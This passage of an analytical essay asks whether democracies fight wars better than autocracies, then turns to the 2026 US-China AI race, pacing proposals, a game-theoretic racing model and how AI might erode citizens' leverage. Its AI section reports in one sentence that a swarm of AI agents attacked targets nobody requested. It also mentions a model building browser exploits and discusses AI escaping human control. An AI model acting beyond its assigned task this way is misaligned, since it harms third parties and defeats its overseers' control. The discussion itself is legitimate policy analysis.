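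If voters punish leaders for casualties, leaders should try to avoid them. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2010) tested this in *Bear Any Burden* with new data on deaths in wars between states from 1900 to 2005. Highly democratic states lost significantly fewer soldiers and civilians than other states. They attribute most of this difference to four policies. Democracies build up more military power in wartime, join stronger coalitions, use battlefield strategies that cost fewer lives, and more often fight in places that do not border their territory, which protects their civilians.

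A country's distance from the fighting is partly luck. When Americans and Australians have gone to war, they have usually had to fight overseas. France, also a democracy, lost about 1.3 million soldiers in the First World War, when the German army was on its soil.

Another possible explanation is wealth. Gartzke (2023), in *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict*, finds in three datasets that richer countries suffer fewer battle deaths, and so do their opponents. Gartzke argues that land and minerals are worth less to a developed economy, which can buy what it needs, so rich countries fight fewer wars over territory and more over other governments' policies. Wars over territory tend to kill more people. An explanation based only on protecting one's own troops does not easily account for the opponents' lower losses, because a democracy that used more firepower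 to protect its troops should kill more of the enemy. Both explanations could still be right, since a country can choose less deadly disputes and also take more care of its soldiers.

### Merom's explanation for lost small wars

Most of the famous cases of democracies giving up were not wars between states. Merom (2003), in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars*, studies France in Algeria, the United States in Vietnam and Israel in Lebanon. Merom defines a small war as one in which a much stronger army uses ground troops against guerrillas. By one count, 43 percent of the 118 international conflicts between 1816 and 1980 were of this kind.

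Merom argues that the strong side used to defeat insurgents because it was willing to massacre, starve and deport people until resistance ended. Democracies after 1945 had more firepower than any ancient empire but could no longer go that far. Merom rejects the common view that insurgents win because they care more about the result. The Kurds and the Tibetans cared a great deal and still failed, and rebels against ancient empires, who risked extermination, nearly always lost.

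The argument has three parts. First, a state that fights with conscripts depends on society to supply them, which Merom calls instrumental dependence. Second, some citizens, often from the educated middle class, come to disagree with the state about how many of its soldiers should die and how brutally the army may behave. Third, these citizens have political influence through the press, protest and elections. Quiggin (2004) notes in a review of the book that it is hard to force people to fight when even a fairly small minority strongly opposes the war, unless the state suppresses dissent. According to a passage quoted in another review (Arreguín-Toft 2005), success in such wars requires a balance between the readiness to bear losses and the readiness "to exact a painful toll from others."

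The Algerian war fits much of this pattern. France had about 400,000 troops there by the end of 1956, many of them conscripts. The army broke the insurgents' network in Algiers in 1957, partly through torture, and by 1960 it had the upper hand in most of the countryside. But the torture became a scandal in France. In January 1961, 75 percent of those who voted in a referendum approved self-determination for Algeria, which became independent the next year.

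Still, the people who did most to destabilize the French government wanted to continue the war. In May 1958, settlers and officers who feared that Paris would negotiate started a revolt that brought down the Fourth Republic, and in April 1961 several generals attempted a coup. France also showed little restraint in the war. Its army moved some two million Algerians out of their homes. If that was not brutal enough to win, it is hard to say what level would have been, and a theory that attributes defeat to restraint is difficult to test unless it specifies that level.

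### Lyall's comparison with autocracies

Merom's three main cases are all democracies that failed, so they cannot show whether autocracies would have done better. The Soviet Union killed civilians on a huge scale in Afghanistan and left in 1989 after losing about 15,000 soldiers. Portugal's dictatorship fought insurgents in Africa for 13 years, until its own officers overthrew it in 1974. Britain, a democracy, defeated a communist insurgency in Malaya.

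Jason Lyall made the comparison systematically in a 2010 article, using 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. Democracies and autocracies tend to fight different kinds of insurgencies, and he tried to correct for this. For example, a foreign occupier has a harder time than a government fighting at home, because it knows less about the people and can always leave. If occupiers won 40 percent of their wars and governments at home won 70 percent, whatever their regime, and democracies were occupiers in three quarters of their wars but autocracies in only one quarter, then democracies would win about 48 percent and autocracies about 63 percent. That 15-point gap would come entirely from how often each fought as an occupier.

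Lyall therefore used matching, which pairs each war fought by a democracy with one fought by an autocracy under similar conditions and discards wars that have no good counterpart. After matching, he found no relationship between democracy and a war's outcome or length.

In a 2009 article based on the same list, Lyall and Isaiah Wilson found that governments beat insurgents about four times in five before the First World War but only about two times in five afterward. They attribute the decline mainly to mechanized armies, whose soldiers travel in vehicles and no longer have to live among villagers. Because democracies were rare in the earlier period, researchers who ignored the date could mistakenly attribute to democracy a decline that affected every kind of state.

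Lyall's result is stronger evidence than three case studies, though matching can only account for conditions that someone has measured. It also does not rule out Merom's mechanism, since public opposition might lose some wars for democracies while other features of democracy win about as many. Getmansky, in *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight*, describes the opposing view that governments beat insurgents by winning people over with public services, which democracies may provide more widely. Zhukov studied almost 200 insurgencies since 1804 and found that democracies were more likely to succeed than autocracies, although how much regime type mattered depended on how strictly success was defined. Lyall's and Zhukov's statistical studies thus disagree about whether democracy helps, but neither supports the claim that it hurts.

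### Violence against enemy civilians

Merom's argument also requires democracies to be more restrained than autocracies, but in wars between states they often have not been. Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant*, studied the killing of civilians in such wars from 1900 to 2003 and found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000. Democracies killed more civilians in wars of attrition than in other wars, and in wars of attrition they killed about as many as autocracies did, or perhaps more.

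*Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes 2006) argues that states attack civilians when a long war makes them desperate to win and to save their own soldiers' lives, or when they want to annex land and remove the people on it. Its main case study is Britain's blockade of Germany in the First World War, which cut off food as well as weapons. In March 1945, American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night. Elected leaders may face particular pressure to use such methods because their soldiers' families can vote against them, unlike the civilians killed.

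The low losses that Valentino and colleagues found among democracies may therefore have come partly at the expense of enemy civilians. But the highest death tolls come largely from the world wars, in which the democracies also had the largest bomber fleets and navies. Few autocracies had the means to kill as many people from a distance.

Quick wars give democracies less reason to attack civilians. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes attributes American restraint in the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq to fast victories over much weaker armies, and doubts that the United States would show the same restraint against a stronger enemy.

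Democracies have used such methods against insurgents too. In the South African War of 1899–1902, Britain burned Boer farms and put the families in camps, where about 28,000 people died, most of them children. At least 14,000 Black Africans died in separate camps. The scandal in Britain led to better conditions in the camps, but Britain still won the war. In the 1950s, Britain hanged more than 1,000 people and detained tens of thousands without trial while defeating the Mau Mau rebels in Kenya. This weakens one reply Merom could make, that public attitudes had changed by 1945. However, much of the abuse in Kenya stayed secret for decades. Britain also relied on fewer conscripts than France did in Algeria, which fits Merom's point about dependence on society.

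Merom assumes that brutality works against insurgents. Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya supports this, at least over the three months or so that he measured. Insurgent attacks fell by 24 percent in villages that Russian artillery had shelled more or less at random, compared with similar villages it had not shelled. The Soviet experience in Afghanistan suggests that brutality does not always work over ten years.

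### Whether leaving a losing war is a failure

Statistics on victory count a withdrawal as a loss or a draw, but the country may be better off than if it had stayed. Looking only one year ahead, it should continue if:

chance of winning this year × value of victory > cost of another year

If victory is worth 100 to a country and a year of war brings losses of 20, the country should fight another year only if its chance of winning that year is above 20 percent. Past losses should not affect the decision. But a leader who started the war may personally lose a further 15 by admitting defeat, and would then prefer to fight on whenever the chance is above 5 percent.

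Replacing the leader can solve this problem. Croco argues in *Peace at What Price* that leaders responsible for a war fight it very differently from successors who are not. Dwight Eisenhower, who had criticized Harry Truman's handling of Korea, reached an armistice six months after taking office. Pierre Mendès France became prime minister in June 1954, promised to end the war in Indochina within about a month, and did. But a new leader can also continue the war, as Richard Nixon did in Vietnam, where about 21,000 Americans died after he became president.

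Autocracies also change leaders, but not on a regular schedule. Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew the Soviet army from Afghanistan, where Leonid Brezhnev had sent it. Iran had driven Iraq out of most of its territory by the summer of 1982, but Ayatollah Khomeini then invaded Iraq and fought for six more years. He accepted a cease-fire in 1988, having gained nothing that would justify the losses. Bennett and Stam find that autocracies are less likely to quit. On that finding, persistence like Khomeini's would count as an advantage whenever the other side gave up first.

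However, a reputation for leaving encourages an enemy to wait. Suppose an insurgent group loses 10 for each year it fights and would gain 40 if the foreign army left. It will hold out if it expects the army to leave in three years, for a total loss of 30, but not if it expects five, for a loss of 50. The United States agreed with the Taliban in February 2020 to withdraw from Afghanistan by May 2021, which gave the Taliban strong reason to wait. They took Kabul in August 2021, as the last American troops were leaving. Iran may similarly be counting on the United States to lose patience in the war that began in February 2026.

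Staying longer in Afghanistan might only have postponed the result. Nearly twenty years of fighting, in which about 2,400 Americans died, had not produced an Afghan government that could survive without foreign troops. By then, leaving was probably the better choice for the United States, though it was a disaster for many of the Afghans who had relied on the Americans. The war may also have lasted years longer than it would have with a conscript army, because American deaths were low and the troops were all volunteers.

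Withdrawal is easiest to defend when the country that leaves has little at stake. The United States outlasted the Soviet Union even though South Vietnam fell. The stakes were higher for Britain in late May 1940, when France was collapsing and the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wanted to find out through Italy what terms Hitler might offer. Churchill argued against it, the cabinet supported him, and Britain fought on for another five years.

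## Whether checks slow democracies in the AI race with China

The United States and China have been rivals for years without going to war, and as of 2026 much of their rivalry concerns artificial intelligence. Many people in Washington argue that domestic rules would let China take the lead. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, summarized the argument as "if we slow ourselves down, China will just jump ahead" and called it "absolutely correct". Whether it is correct depends on how big the American lead is and what the checks delay.

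### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

American companies have the most capable models, but their lead is a matter of months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On December 3, 2026, the best of them was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leaders, so China is ahead in this category.

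The 93-day gap covers only publicly available models, and companies in both countries may have better ones in private. The gap also varies by skill. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that China's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking, is six to seven months behind. GLM-5.3 is still dangerous. In a test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

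The American lead in chips is much larger. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites a projection that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic has a commercial interest in export controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. But Epoch AI, which does not sell models, also finds a wide gap, with 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 going to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

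America's lead over China in AI models is smaller than its lead in chips would suggest. Bogaart and colleagues report that new computing capacity doubles every nine months. At that rate, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute would be about two years behind, but Chinese models are only three to seven months behind. This is partly because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers rather than train models. Anthropic attributes the rest of the difference to Chinese talent, smuggled or rented American chips, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

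China has the advantage in energy. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and adds capacity much faster. So far chips have mattered more, but this could change. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in.

Adoption is the hardest to compare. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) reports that users downloaded Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, three billion times in six months. But a downloaded model may go unused, and Anthropic says businesses still prefer the closed frontier models. China is well ahead in factories, where it installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, by the industry federation's count, although many of them do not use advanced AI.

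### How much of the lead comes from political institutions

Anthropic attributes the chip lead to inventive companies in several democracies and to export controls that three American administrations have maintained. Neither is clearly a result of democracy.

Some of the key chip companies started under authoritarian governments. Samsung began its push into memory chips in 1983, when South Korea was a dictatorship. TSMC, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, began in Taiwan in 1987, a few months before the government ended nearly four decades of martial law.

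The lead also belongs to only one democracy, the United States. Anthropic describes China as the only other country with well-funded, highly talented labs pursuing the frontier. If elections and checks were the main cause of the lead, we would expect Japan, Germany and Britain to have such labs too. Gat's argument that the democracies owed their victories to the size of the United States seems to apply here.

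America's political institutions probably help attract people and money. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American research institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Many may have stayed because they could publish freely and start companies, though high pay and good universities would also have attracted them. Investors also have less reason than in China to fear that the government will suddenly turn on a successful company.

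Export controls depend more on executive power than on open debate. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China by issuing a rule, without a new vote in Congress. An autocracy can do the same with goods whose supply it controls, as China did in 2025 with rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. China would find it harder to get the kind of cooperation the United States got from the Netherlands and Japan, which limited their own companies' sales of chipmaking machines.

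An official who can quickly adopt a policy alone can also quickly drop it. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, a powerful model one generation old, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. A House committee responded by approving the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would let Congress block such sales. Giving Congress this veto might protect the US lead by making existing export controls harder to loosen.

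The companies involved disagree about the export controls, and each has money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell its chips and argues that a ban pushes China to develop its own. Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on developing chips before the controls and has made little progress on the hardest steps. It wants to close the loopholes in the controls. American law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it, and the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the American position on China was hardening by July 2026. *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* (Fedasiuk, 2026) proposes exporting American compute to everyone except China.

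### What the American checks delay

Slow legislation mostly delays limits on AI. American companies do not need permission from Congress to train a model, so they can continue while Congress is deadlocked. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) complains that AI can go from a toy to something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the years Congress may take to act. California, New York and Illinois have passed AI laws, but these mainly require companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

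The White House has also preferred voluntary promises. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that six companies signed an accord on safety practices on September 29, 2026. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The most abrupt interruption of 2026 came from the executive branch, not from any check on it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that government action in June took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, was apparently defending the same episode when he said in The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) that brief curbs on foreign access to Anthropic's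 Fable and Mythos models were meant to keep infrastructure safe. Eighteen days is about a fifth of the 93-day lead, but losing customers for that long does not necessarily delay the next model.

Lawsuits have mostly cost AI companies money rather than delayed them. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That was about 5 percent of what it raised in a single funding round the following February.

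Local opposition to data centers may matter more, because it affects compute directly. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, found that opponents blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local measures that CNBC counted. But companies can often build elsewhere, and capacity is still growing fast. If local opposition kept new capacity 10 percent below what it would otherwise be, then with capacity doubling every nine months, the United States would reach any given level about six weeks late. That delay would noticeably shorten a three-month lead but not erase it.

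### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

Some limits on military AI come from the companies that make it. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic and three other companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic did not allow its Claude models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's involvement.

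In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use", and in February he gave Anthropic a deadline to drop its two limits. The company refused, and on February 27 Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, with up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that would keep military contractors from using Claude in their defense work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night.

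Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law.

The government's best argument is that elected officials should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, and that a commander cannot depend on a supplier who may object during a war. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law does not yet account for what AI can do.

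Anthropic's limits seem to have delayed the military very little. American forces began striking Iran the day after the ban, using the Maven targeting system, which reportedly still ran Claude. The government's response could have damaged the American position more than the limits did, because it risked driving away many of the customers of one of the country's leading AI companies. By September relations had improved enough for Anthropic to sign the White House accord.

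Chinese companies are much less able to refuse government demands. A 2017 law obliges organizations to support the state's intelligence work, and Anthropic says the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This may give the army quicker access to new models, but it also means that nobody outside the government can make it reconsider a bad use of them.

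### China's own restraints

China regulated AI services earlier and more strictly than the United States did. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to register them with the government within ten working days of launch. In August 2023 the government added rules for generative AI, which require a security review before a chatbot that can influence public opinion is released to the public.

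For the review, guidance from February 2024 required companies to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of training data by hand, and 96 percent had to be acceptable. Companies also had to write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and it had to refuse 95 percent of those asked in a test. They needed another 500 questions to check that the model did not refuse too often, including on subjects such as China's political system.

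The review delayed releases at first. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. Approvals then became routine, and by the end of 2024 regulators had cleared 302 services. The rules also exempt research and internal use, so they do little to slow the training of frontier models.

Beijing has probably held its companies back more by telling them which chips to use. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The attempt failed, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training, and the model came out late. The next month, the newspaper reported that regulators had told the largest technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The policy may eventually help China if it gives Huawei the customers it needs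 to improve, but for now it adds to the shortage that American controls created.

China's leaders can also frighten investors. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest in the world. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticized the regulators in public.

These rules all restrain companies, not the government. No court or legislature could overrule the officials who wanted DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips. China therefore does face delays, but its leaders can remove most of the obstacles whenever they decide that speed matters more.

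### A model of racing and caution

Even if checks cost the United States some time, the lost time could make AI safer. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analyzed this trade-off in a 2013 paper, *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams are racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest value of c − s. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk:

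chance of disaster = 1 − winner's precautions

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it does not care who wins.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The trailing team can win only by taking fewer precautions than s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. That would give it a payoff of at most s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e) × s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ ÷ e. The most caution the leader can afford is:

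leader's precautions = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

To put this in months, suppose that full precautions would slow a team by a year. A three-month lead is then 0.25. These are the chances of disaster when the leader is as careful as it can afford to be:

| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 6 months | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |

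The percentages depend on the invented year, but a longer lead or less enmity gives the leader more room for caution whatever year is chosen. This supports Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months, provided that the leader uses the lead to improve safety. It also supports diplomacy, because halving the enmity in this example helps as much as doubling the lead.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams to a race can increase the danger, and an American company's closest competitor is usually another American company. If two of them are a month apart and equally hostile, the leader can take only 1/12 of the precautions needed for complete safety without losing its lead, and the chance of disaster is 92 percent. A law that bound both companies equally would let them use the country's three-month lead over China to take more precautions, which would lower the chance to 75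 percent.

They also found, to their surprise, that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities. A team that does not know it is behind has less reason to take risks. Published rankings like the one Raschka used could therefore make a race more dangerous, although governments also need such information to check that a rival is keeping an agreement.

In the model, the race has a single finish line. Anthropic rejects that assumption and expects a continuing contest in which a country that falls behind can catch up later. If Anthropic is right, losing a few months would matter less, and companies would have less reason to cut corners.

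### Amodei's proposal to slow down

By September 2026 Amodei had changed his emphasis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. AI now helps build its successors, so progress has sped up sharply since about the summer. A swarm of OpenAI's agents also recently carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

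The plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects could pull ahead and China could come to dominate them militarily. In the racing model, this is the right rule against a rival that takes no precautions, but the leader could slow down more if the rival were less reckless or less hostile.

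In a follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still opposes a pause and wants to keep the export controls, but proposes a legal speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

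If each 90-day wait delayed American progress by 90 days and China did not slow down, the first wait would use up nearly all of America's 93-day lead and the second would put China ahead. The real delay would probably be shorter, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Chinese companies that learn from American models by distillation would also slow down when those models improved more slowly.

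### The critics

Leavy calls the plan a gift to China. In this view, a country can win either by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by being the first to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and the plan threatens both. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so rules that require owners to withdraw dangerous models would discourage American companies from releasing open ones. Developing countries would then build on Chinese open models, which are already ahead of American ones. Trump responded to Amodei's essay by declaring that whoever wins AI, wins.

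Speed can also be defended on safety grounds. *The free world must prevail*, an older essay from Situational Awareness, warns that the greatest danger is a close race in which neither side dares to be careful, so every month of lead matters. If the most dangerous period is still ahead, a country might do better to build up its lead now and use it later to be more careful. But a company that is always afraid of losing its lead may never decide to use it.

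Others accept the need to slow down but do not trust the companies to manage it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Competitors who agree to limit their progress may be breaking antitrust law, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Their concern is reasonable, since an agreement among the leading companies could also protect them from new competitors. But the racing model shows what is lost if nobody can coordinate the companies, and so far Congress has not coordinated them.

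Other critics reject the idea of a race. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but questions what it means to lead. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more of its factories, and a small advantage on a test does not produce drones, minerals or trained soldiers. A very large American lead could cause a war if China's leaders decided to act against Taiwan before it was too late. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it will obey whichever government builds it.

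*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* questions the claim that China's political system makes it a threat to other countries. It notes that Amodei has described the Chinese people as the most likely victims of their government's use of AI, but repression at home is not evidence of a plan to dominate democracies abroad. This is a fair objection to a weak argument, but even if a government has no plans for conquest, its rivals have reason to worry about what it could do with a large military advantage.

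Those who most fear AI itself want firm limits even if the United States loses its lead. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop, not just slow down. If AI would move beyond human control after six more generations of models, a 14-day wait for each would delay that by only 84 days. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop even if its competitors do not. The strongest objection is that the competitors would then build the same systems, perhaps less carefully. But a leading company that stopped might also persuade governments to act.

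Other campaigners want all the competitors to slow down together. Hiscott and Hendrycks report the launch of Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the idea when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. They agreed to less: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange planned for November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity.

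The United States would not necessarily lose its lead under an agreement. In the racing model, if both sides take full precautions, they slow down equally and the leader still wins. The leader can also win if the other side cheats a little. If the United States had a three-month lead and full precautions delayed it by a year, it would stay ahead as long as China took at least three quarters of the same precautions. Inspectors would therefore have to detect large violations but not every small one. That may be feasible for the biggest training runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, but it would be much harder for software improvements that a small team can make in private.

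## How AI could strengthen or remove the sources of democratic advantage

Most of the advantages researchers attribute to democracy exist because rulers need other people. Voters can punish a leader for a bad war because the leader needs their votes, and Parliament could limit William III because he needed its taxes. Soldiers and officials also have some power because they can fight badly or withhold bad news. If AI does more of these people's work, rulers will need fewer of them, and the advantages could shrink even in countries that keep holding elections.

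*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer the state deliberately, for example by voting, and the state cannot run without them. The second reason is easy to overlook because no state has ever managed without people. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had to educate them and often had to give them rights, which Kulveit and colleagues think helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies.

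AI could weaken this dependence without any sudden takeover by machines. Competition between states would speed this up, since a country that kept people in jobs machines did better would fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry that humanity as a whole, rulers included, will lose control. But the balance between democracies and autocracies could change much earlier, as soon as leaders depended noticeably less on voters, taxpayers or soldiers.

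### Wars with fewer casualties

Elected leaders may choose their wars carefully because voters would punish them severely for defeat. Under the simple rule for when a leader attacks, a leader who weighs defeat four times as heavily as victory needs an 80 percent chance of winning. If machines did most of the fighting and voters therefore punished defeat only half as severely, the leader would need a 67 percent chance. Out of 100 opportunities for war, the leader would then attack 33 times instead of 20. The win rate would fall from 90 to 83 percent, and defeats would rise from two to five or six.

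An autocrat who already had little to fear from defeat would change less than a democratic leader, so the two would behave more alike. Low casualties have already weakened one American check on presidential war-making. The Obama administration justified ignoring the War Powers deadline in Libya partly on the grounds that no Americans had died.

Fewer deaths could help democracies endure long wars, where they have done worst, though this is useful only if the war is worth continuing. By Mueller's formula, a war with a tenth of the casualties would keep about 15 percentage points more public support. A state that fights with machines also depends less on conscripts, whose families and friends are a major source of opposition in Merom's account.

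A war fought by machines would still put some political pressure on leaders. The enemy can attack cities or cut off oil, as Iran did by closing the Strait of Hormuz, and voters feel the effects at home.

### Revenue without taxpayers

Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Such a state can buy the loyalty of its elite and army, and has less reason to give its citizens a say in government.

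The United States is still far from this. In fiscal year 2024, income and payroll taxes on individuals raised about 84 percent of federal revenue, and the corporate income tax about 11 percent. Suppose, to simplify, that a government gets 85 percent of its revenue from wages and the rest from AI companies. If a fifth of workers go on strike, it loses 17 percent of its revenue. If the shares are reversed, it loses only 3 percent.

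A legislature could still vote on taxes no matter who paid them, but a leader may find it easier to bargain with a few companies than with a legislature. President Trump's demand for a share of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to China is a small example of an executive arranging income with a company.

Some remedies for lost jobs could make people more dependent on the state. Amodei suggests that taxes on AI companies could fund a universal basic income, or that governments could set up capital accounts for everyone. A government could threaten to stop paying an income more easily than it could seize property people already own, at least where courts protect property, so the accounts might preserve more of people's leverage.

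Oil income seems more likely to keep autocracies in place than to destroy established democracies, so the comparison with oil states doesn't show that democracies would collapse. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more autocratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross later found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies, so the effect may depend on who controls the income.

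### Soldiers and police who can refuse

In August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Two years earlier, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly more, so a refusal evidently works only if enough others refuse too.

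Suppose an illegal order needs ten units to carry it out, and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all ten obey only 35 percent of the time, but if one control room that is equally likely to obey can send machines instead, the chance is 90 percent. Amodei warns that an automated drone army might obey orders that trained soldiers would refuse. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that his main concern is having too few "fingers on the button".

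Automation could also remove one of the main military weaknesses of autocracies by making coup-proofing unnecessary. An autocrat who could rely on machines to follow orders would not need to weaken the army to prevent a coup. The danger would then come from people who maintained the software or knew how to take it over. An autocrat who feared them might divide control of the machines among rival agencies, which would weaken the military again.

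For now, rulers still need people to use force. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that surveillance depends on people for enforcement, and that those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Russia has used drones on a huge scale in Ukraine but still has to recruit hundreds of thousands of soldiers a year.

Watching people is easier to automate. Page (2026) notes in *AI and democracy* that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for 16 million people, or about one for every 60. Software could read everyone's messages at a fraction of the cost.

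### How far the argument holds

*Gradual Disempowerment* offers mechanisms and historical comparisons but does not estimate how quickly any of this will happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that such scenarios commonly assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations and investors, and a country whose economy and politics were breaking down might struggle to keep them.

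People could also use the leverage they have today to protect themselves later, for example by electing legislators who ban certain weapons or give courts new powers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies will use their growing wealth to influence those legislators.

AI may also make it easier for citizens to deliberately control their leaders. Page describes an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true claims from false ones, though they improved no more than people who used an ordinary internet search. In Brazil, activists built a program called Rosie that checks legislators' expense claims and publishes the suspicious ones. Such tools can expose a leader's misconduct, but voters still need some way to remove that leader.

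The argument seems strongest for autocracies, because their people have few formal rights to protect them if the ruler stops needing them. In a democracy, the public's loss of leverage would probably matter most when a leader was already trying to escape the law.

### What an autocrat can see

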